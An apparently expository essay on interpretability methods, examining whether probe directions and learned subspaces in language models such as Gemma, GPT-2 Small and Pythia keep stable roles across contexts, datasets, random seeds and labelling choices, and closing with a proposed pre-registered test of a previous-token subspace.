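These results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. This may be because the prompt tells the model it is Darwin but makes no claims about the aether, whereas in the chakras conversation the model itself makes claims about chakras. If the direction represents "true within this conversation", it should reverse only in the chakras conversation. A less likely explanation is that Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's part of the conversation, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers. Sturgeon and colleagues report that scoring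 statements in the model's part made no significant difference. The experiments also used different models and probes, so the first explanation needs a direct test.

A truth direction can reverse even without a conversation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of these statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly all of them, while those in the middle layers classified them well. One possible explanation is that layers 4 to 10 represent whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, but do not yet combine this with the "not" in "Paris is not in France". The direction would then have a stable role that matches truth only in affirmative sentences.

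### The same push with opposite effects

So far, the evidence from Gemma concerns what a probe can read. Because Lampinen and colleagues recorded activations after the answer, they could not easily test whether the direction affected that answer. So they found another direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "Yes". They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations.

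Steering made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. Its effect on answers to the consciousness questions was similar before and after the conversation.

This is stronger evidence against a stable causal role than the reversed margins, because the same change had opposite effects on the output. The direction may still have kept its readable role. It might hold "the true answer is yes", which later components turn into an answer that fits the part the model is playing. A model that consistently gives false answers would then respond to the steering by saying "No". Gemma answered every chakra question incorrectly after that conversation, which fits this explanation, but the experiment does not test it. The experiment also does not show that the direction Lampinen and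 colleagues read at the answer token has any causal role, because the steering used a direction from a different position.

### Why position and token identity may be different

None of these experiments tests a subspace for the current token, the previous token or the position, such as those Huang and Hahn found in GPT-2 Small. Those properties depend only on the sequence of tokens, so they have no version that holds only within a conversation, as truth does. For example, nothing said in a conversation can change which token came before "licence".

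Factuality is more abstract. To judge whether "Yes" is a true answer, a model has to interpret the question, recall relevant information and determine whose claims to follow. A probe may pick up any of several properties that usually coincide with truth, such as being the expected answer or agreeing with the rest of the text. Topic may be an intermediate case, since it depends on meaning but not on whether the text is correct.

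The reversals in Gemma are therefore only weak evidence that a previous-token subspace would change its role. An easy check would be to look for such a subspace in Gemma and test whether a probe trained on short texts can still predict the previous token from it at the end of the chakras conversation.

### When the statistics change over a text

Lampinen and colleagues argue that their results also challenge the usual interpretation of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which assumes that each feature keeps its meaning throughout a text. They cite *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which examines the assumptions about token order built into SAEs.

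An SAE's training objective adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty separately for each token. Lubana and colleagues show that this is equivalent to assuming

P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

where z_t is the list of feature strengths at token t, and P is the same function at every token. The formula makes two assumptions. Knowing which features are active at one token does not help predict which are active at the next, and the typical number of active features stays the same throughout the text. In a text about chess, the first assumption is clearly wrong, because a feature for chess that is active now will probably be active again soon.

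Activations from two language models violated both assumptions. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at a given position rose steadily from the beginning of a text, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal built to have unchanging statistics. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance.

Lubana and colleagues therefore propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity between the predictable part and the slowly changing half of the activations was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAE features. In short stories, the predictable part also grouped tokens by event, while the SAE features mostly grouped them by word.

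A subspace's statistics can change without its role changing. A position subspace takes a different value at every token, so its statistics change throughout a text even if it only ever holds position. Temporal Feature Analysis uses one fixed list of directions for both parts of the activation at every token, and lets only the features' values depend on earlier tokens. The results are a good reason to doubt the SAE's assumptions about values, but they don't show that any direction changes its meaning.

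*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence of short-term stability. After a feature was active at one token, a signal along its direction persisted at later tokens. Adding feature strengths from the previous token also helped reconstruct the current activation, mostly along the same directions.

Huang and Hahn's NDM also ignores the order of tokens. If the best partition differed between early and late tokens, NDM would learn a compromise between the two. Training it separately on early and late tokens and comparing the results would show how much this matters.

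### Does each text have its own subspace?

An informal experiment posted online raises the more radical possibility that each text uses a different subspace. The researcher collected activations from every layer and token of Llama 3 8B as it processed a text, then ranked directions by how much of the activations' overall size they accounted for. The researcher then restricted the model to the highest-ranked directions and looked for the smallest number that let it predict the text as well as before. For one text, this was 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions.

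The texts' subspaces overlapped about as much as random subspaces would. Two random subspaces that each fill 46% of the space share about 21% of it (0.46 × 0.46). In a larger sample of about 1,200 generated texts, even the least-used direction belonged to roughly half of the texts' subspaces. The researcher concluded that the model has no directions reserved for a particular domain, and described the work as a null result.

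The experiment does show that the directions along which activations vary most differ between texts, but this can happen even when every role is fixed. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for formal language and −1 for informal, and the second is 1 for law and −1 for sport. One text alternates between formal passages on law and informal ones on sport, so its activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which vary only along (1, 1). Another text alternates between formal passages on sport and informal ones on law. Its activations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which vary only along (1, −1). The main directions of the two texts are orthogonal, even though the coordinates represent formality and subject in both.

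A direction can also drop out of the ranking because the variable it represents stays constant in the text. A direction for bracket depth would rank far lower on a novel than on computer code, but its role could be the same in both.

The method also combines all the layers, even though a direction may have different roles at different layers. It ranks directions by size, but a small component can matter more to the prediction than a large one. Short texts are a further problem because 60 tokens across 32 layers give only 1,920 activations, which can span at most 1,920 dimensions.

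### How much of a circuit recurs across inputs

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined whether the same parts of a model matter each time it performs a task. They studied five models and six tasks, including addition and the indirect object task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every unit contributed to the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The units were attention heads and whole MLPs in one version and individual MLP neurons in another.

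Reuse here means the average share of an example's circuit that also appears in at least half of the other examples' circuits for the same task. If an example's circuit has 20 units and 15 of them meet this threshold, its share is 75%. The table shows the median reuse across models and tasks, using two methods of estimating each unit's contribution.

| Units | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% |
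| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The models therefore use mostly the same heads and MLPs from one example to the next, but largely different neurons. Under a stricter criterion, which counts a head or MLP as reused only if it appears in every example's circuit, average reuse with EAP-IG fell to 38.5%. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

Li and Subramani measure which units contribute to an answer, not what information they carry, so the amount of reuse they find doesn't show whether a unit keeps the same role. A neuron that responds only when the previous token is "John" always represents the same thing, but it will matter in prompts about John and not in prompts about Mary, so its reuse will be low. An MLP can be reused on every input while adding different information each time.

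The difference between MLPs and neurons also matters for subspaces. If a subspace holds a whole variable, it should matter on most inputs that use the variable, while neurons that represent particular values should matter only on some of them. One could test this by treating each of Huang and Hahn's subspaces as a unit and measuring its reuse in the same way. A previous-token subspace should recur across prompts with different names, even if hardly any single neuron does.

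## How much does a role depend on the method, the data and the label?

Such a test would use subspaces from a single partition. Huang and Hahn trained NDM with 24 combinations of settings, scored each resulting partition on their five patching tests, and kept the one with the highest average. All the roles they describe for GPT-2 Small belong to that partition. Different settings, training text or labels might have led to different roles.

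### Twenty-four partitions

Huang and Hahn varied three hyperparameters: how many stored activations NDM searches for a nearest neighbour, how much information two subspaces must share before they merge, and how long NDM trains between merges. The average Gini coefficient ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, with a median of 0.63. Eighteen of the 24 settings scored above 0.6, the level the researchers consider satisfactory.

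The score of 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the same tests were used to choose the best setting and to report its score. Scores tended to rise with a larger search and longer training, so the result isn't pure luck. NDM's lead over the alternatives also doesn't depend on choosing the best setting, since all but two of the settings beat the 0.56 of the partition made from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which was itself the best of 13. A cleaner procedure would choose the settings on some circuits and report the score on others.

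The partitions vary more across settings than their scores do. Depending on the settings, layer 4 had between 5 and 14 subspaces and layer 9 between 5 and 19. Two settings both scored 0.71 to two decimal places, but one divided layer 6 into 11 subspaces and the other into 15. Huang and Hahn interpreted the partition with the very slightly higher score. They don't say whether the other partition also has a subspace for position, or one that mixes repetition with the current token.

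The best merging threshold also varied between models. It was 0.04 for GPT-2 Small, 0.02 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.01 for Gemma-2-2B. It is hard to see how a researcher would choose a threshold for a model without known circuits or a task like the Nobel prize prompts.

In all 24 runs, NDM also started from blocks of 32 dimensions, half the size of an attention head in GPT-2, and assumed that the subspaces were orthogonal. Huang and Hahn think the block size matters a lot but lacked the computing power to test others properly. They list the orthogonality assumption as a possible reason why some subspaces have no clear interpretation.

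Suppose a model stores variable a along (1, 0) and variable b along (1, 1) in a two-dimensional space, so that the activation is (a + b, b). If we split the space into its two coordinates, the second holds b alone, but the first holds a + b. If we split it along (1, −1) and (1, 1), the first part depends only on a and the second on a + 2b. An orthogonal partition can isolate either variable, but the other subspace will then contain a mixture. A researcher might conclude that the mixed subspace changes its role, although the model always stores a and b in the same way.

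### A subspace that moves with the prompt

NDM fixes a subspace and leaves its role to be discovered. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, preprint, August 2026) instead fixes the role of one of its subspaces and lets the subspace change with the model's prediction. The paper divides the activation at the last token of a prompt into four parts. The first, P, is the projection onto the unembedding vector of the token the model predicts, so P lies along the vector for "Paris" when the model predicts "Paris" and along the vector for "Yes" when it predicts "Yes".

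The label "the direction of the predicted token" is therefore correct for P on every prompt, but only by definition. No single projection matrix isolates P, so the label isn't evidence that a fixed subspace keeps its role.

Guda then removes P from every activation in a set of prompts and applies principal component analysis to the rest. The directions along which the prompts differ most form D, the next most important ones form S, and everything left over forms F, which has thousands of dimensions. D is the same for every prompt in the set, but it depends on which prompts the set contains. Guda measures its effective size with the participation ratio:

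(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

Four directions with equal variance count as 4²/4 = 4 effective dimensions, while two directions with variances of 9 and 1 count as 100/82, or about 1.2. Across ten instruction-tuned models, D averaged 4.0 effective dimensions on short questions with one-token answers and 13.6 on the openings of stories. In follow-up experiments, Guda found that rewording the questions or adding clutter hardly changed the number of effective dimensions, but including more genuinely different items raised it. Any role we assign to D is therefore specific to one model and one set of prompts.

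D and S have different effects on the output. Guda scrambled each with a random rotation while the models continued the story openings. Scrambling D usually changed the text within a token or two, and in 42% of cases it changed the kind of response, for example to a request for clarification instead of a story. Scrambling S took effect after five or six tokens on average and changed the kind of response in only 9% of cases. But scrambling the most variable part of F had much the same effect as scrambling S. Guda therefore describes the four parts as measurement bins along a continuum and doesn't claim that the model itself is divided this way.

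### Would the same subspaces come back?

A method can also give different results on the same data with the same settings, because training often starts from random numbers. Researchers have studied this mainly in SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both used the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

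Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. An SAE has one vector for detecting each feature and another for writing it back, and they counted a feature as shared if each of its vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vector of its partner. Only 42% of the features were shared, and in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

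Features that appear in only one of two SAEs can still have convincing labels. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words.

Earlier results showed SAEs to be more consistent across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite figures of over 90% shared features for GPT-2. Those SAEs were smaller and used an older design, which Paulo and Belrose also found more stable. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features, so the inconsistency may grow as researchers look for more features.

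Runs that find different directions might still find the same subspace. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between directions from different runs is 2/3, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report something similar in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of the residual stream, each with a different seed. On average, a feature of one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. As a group, the features that almost never reappeared occupied a region of the space that recurred across runs. A classifier trained to recognise these features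 by their directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another.

However, the unstable features fill a large region, 59% to 65% of the space by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure. That would be roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%, so finding such a region twice is much easier than finding the same 32-dimensional subspace for position twice. The result makes it plausible that NDM's subspaces are reproducible, but it doesn't test whether they are.

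Huang and Hahn don't report repeating NDM with different seeds. They start its rotation matrix at the identity, so a new seed would mainly change which activations are used at each training step. The starting point should be tested too, because they found that initialisation "matters a lot" in their alternative version, which repeatedly splits the space in two. Putting a quarter of the dimensions in the first block and the rest in the second gave quite different results from the opposite order, although the two problems are mathematically equivalent.

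A comparison of two runs should use their subspaces rather than their rotation matrices, because rotating the coordinates inside a block changes the matrix but none of the distances that NDM measures. The overlap score that Shai and colleagues used would work. It is 1 for identical subspaces and would be about 32/768, or 0.04, for two random 32-dimensional subspaces. A position subspace that scored near 1 in every pair of runs would be a much safer basis for a label than one that appeared in only one run.

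### The text behind the partition

When Huang and Hahn replaced MiniPile with OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data, the scores of the two best settings fell from 0.71 to 0.61 and 0.60. The other four settings they compared also scored lower. They had chosen these settings using MiniPile, so a full search on OpenWebText might recover some of the loss.

The drop came entirely from tests 2 to 5, which concern the subject's position, the subject's name and the starting year. Test 1, which concerns the previous token, showed no drop. This is further evidence that the previous-token subspace is among the more dependable, since NDM can isolate that information with either collection of text.

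Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile works better because it is more varied. This makes sense because whether two variables are independent depends on the text. Suppose all the French texts in one collection are about cooking and all the English ones are about football. Language then determines subject, so the two variables share one bit of information if the languages are equally common. In another collection, each language covers both subjects equally often, so the variables share no information. NDM would be more likely to merge the two variables on the first collection and to separate them on the second, even though the model is the same.

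How well the training text matches the model may matter, as well as how varied the text is. Cho and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that SAEs agreed better across seeds when trained on text generated by the model under study. Nobody seems to have tried this with NDM.

The choice of text can also mislead researchers when they interpret a direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues described an early case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran BERT on a large set of sentences, picked a neuron in the final layer, and read the sentences that activated it most. These seemed to share a simple theme, but on a different dataset the same neuron appeared to encode a different concept. The same thing happened with directions that combine several neurons.

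For example, a direction might respond equally to dates and to song titles. In an encyclopedia with many dates and few songs, the strongest examples would all contain dates, while in a collection of music reviews, nearly all would contain song titles. A label based on either set of examples would describe that dataset well but fail on the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common datasets covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They recommend using several datasets.

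Later work has found the same weakness in other forms. The truth probes that misclassified negated statements were trained on affirmative ones, and Guda's D changes size with the prompts. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) raises a related concern about studying a simplified version of a model in place of the original. Convincing descriptions are also easy to produce. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues obtained plausible automatic explanations for SAE features even in transformers with random weights.

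### Two labels that fit the same examples

Subspace 0 at layer 4 of GPT-2 Small matched the whole phrase "for a while" at the token "while", not just the token itself. Before seeing that example, a researcher could reasonably have labelled the subspace "current token", but "current phrase" would have fitted equally well. Most tokens aren't part of a fixed phrase, and for those tokens the two labels predict the same matches.

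More examples of ordinary text may not help much. If one token in 50 completes a fixed phrase, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 36% chance of containing none (0.98^50). Telling the labels apart takes far fewer examples if the inputs are chosen so that the labels' predictions differ. The table also includes a third candidate, "last three tokens", and shows whether the activations at the final word should match under each label.

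| Inputs compared | Current token | Current phrase | Last three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "for a while" in two unrelated texts | Match | Match | Match |
| "for a while" and "it rained while" | Match | No match | No match |
| "bought a lamp" and "under the lamp" | Match | Match | No match |

The first comparison can't distinguish between the three labels. The second rules out either "current token" or both of the other two labels, and the third distinguishes "current phrase" from "last three tokens". The "for a while" example alone can't show whether the subspace responds to phrases or simply covers the last three tokens.

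### When the map supplies the answer

A supervised search can also make a wrong label fit if the map between the network and the proposed algorithm is too flexible. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a rotation as this map, but in principle the map could be nonlinear. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that sufficiently flexible nonlinear maps can align a network with almost any algorithm.

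For example, one very small network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and stores a single number from 1 to 4. It outputs "true" if the number is above 3.5.

| Inputs | Stored number | Output | Variables in algorithm A | Variables in algorithm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | False | First is 0, second is 0 | Inputs match, first is 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | False | First is 0, second is 1 | Inputs differ, first is 0 |
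| 1, 0 | 3 | False | First is 1, second is 0 | Inputs differ, first is 1 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | True | First is 1, second is 1 | Inputs match, first is 1 |

Algorithm A outputs "true" if both inputs are 1. Algorithm B first checks whether the inputs match, then outputs "true" if they do and the first one is 1. A flexible map can translate the stored number into either algorithm's variables and back.

To test algorithm B, we can take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, and replace the base's value for "inputs match" with the source's. The variables become "inputs match, first is 1". The table translates this into the number 4, and the network outputs "true", as algorithm B predicts. Every other swap for algorithm B also succeeds, as does every swap for algorithm A. The network only checks whether one number is large enough, but both algorithms get a perfect score because the table supplies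 the rest of the computation.

A rotation could not do this, because a single number has only one dimension and can't contain two orthogonal directions. Restricting the map to rotations prevents the most extreme cases, but it doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses. Geiger and colleagues' tests with random weights showed that even a rotation can find meaningless subspaces in a large enough network. A linear map can also miss a variable that the network uses. We can't decide how flexible the map should be from the score alone.

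Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights can serve as a control, since a high score there would show that the map is too flexible. Testing the map on new inputs can also help, because a lookup table has no entry for an input it hasn't seen. However, a flexible map may still fit a rule that happens to extend to those inputs.

NDM is less prone to this problem because its training uses neither the model's output nor any proposed algorithm. But it gives the person who writes the labels more freedom.

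### A test that could fail

To limit that freedom, researchers would have to fix both the subspace and its label before looking at the test data. A test of the 64-dimensional previous-token subspace at layer 4 of GPT-2 Small could proceed as follows.

1. Record the projection matrix, the similarity threshold and a label that a program can check, such as "the token immediately before this one, or none at the start of a text". Record the closest rival as well, in this case "the previous two tokens", and decide what success rate would count as a pass.

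2. Train NDM on text that excludes certain types, such as computer code and dialogue, and fix the subspace before testing it on them. For randomly chosen tokens of each type, count how many of the matches from other documents share the previous token. Do the same for random subspaces with 64 dimensions, to see what success rate to expect by chance.

3. Construct a few hundred examples of each rare pattern that might break the label, including repeated words, fixed phrases, words split into several tokens and the first token of a text. Report each pattern separately, because an average over ordinary text would hide a failure on any of them. If the label holds in 300 out of 300 independent examples of a pattern, its failure rate there is probably below 1%.

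4. Place the same short passage near the beginning of a text and again after several hundred tokens of unrelated material, and check whether the label holds equally well in both places. In a model trained for conversation, also place it before and after an exchange like the one about chakras that reversed Gemma's factuality direction.

5. Patch the subspace using pairs of inputs that differ in the previous token, then using pairs that have the same previous token but differ in position or topic. Only the first set of patches should change the output, and the change should be the one that the label predicts. Include examples from steps 2 to 4, so that the causal test covers more than one family of prompts.

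6. Repeat the procedure with partitions from different random seeds and from a second collection of text. Match the subspaces by their overlap, not by which one best fits the label.

If the label failed only on code, the researchers could reasonably narrow it to "previous token in prose". They would then need new examples to test the narrower label, because they would have used the old ones to write it.
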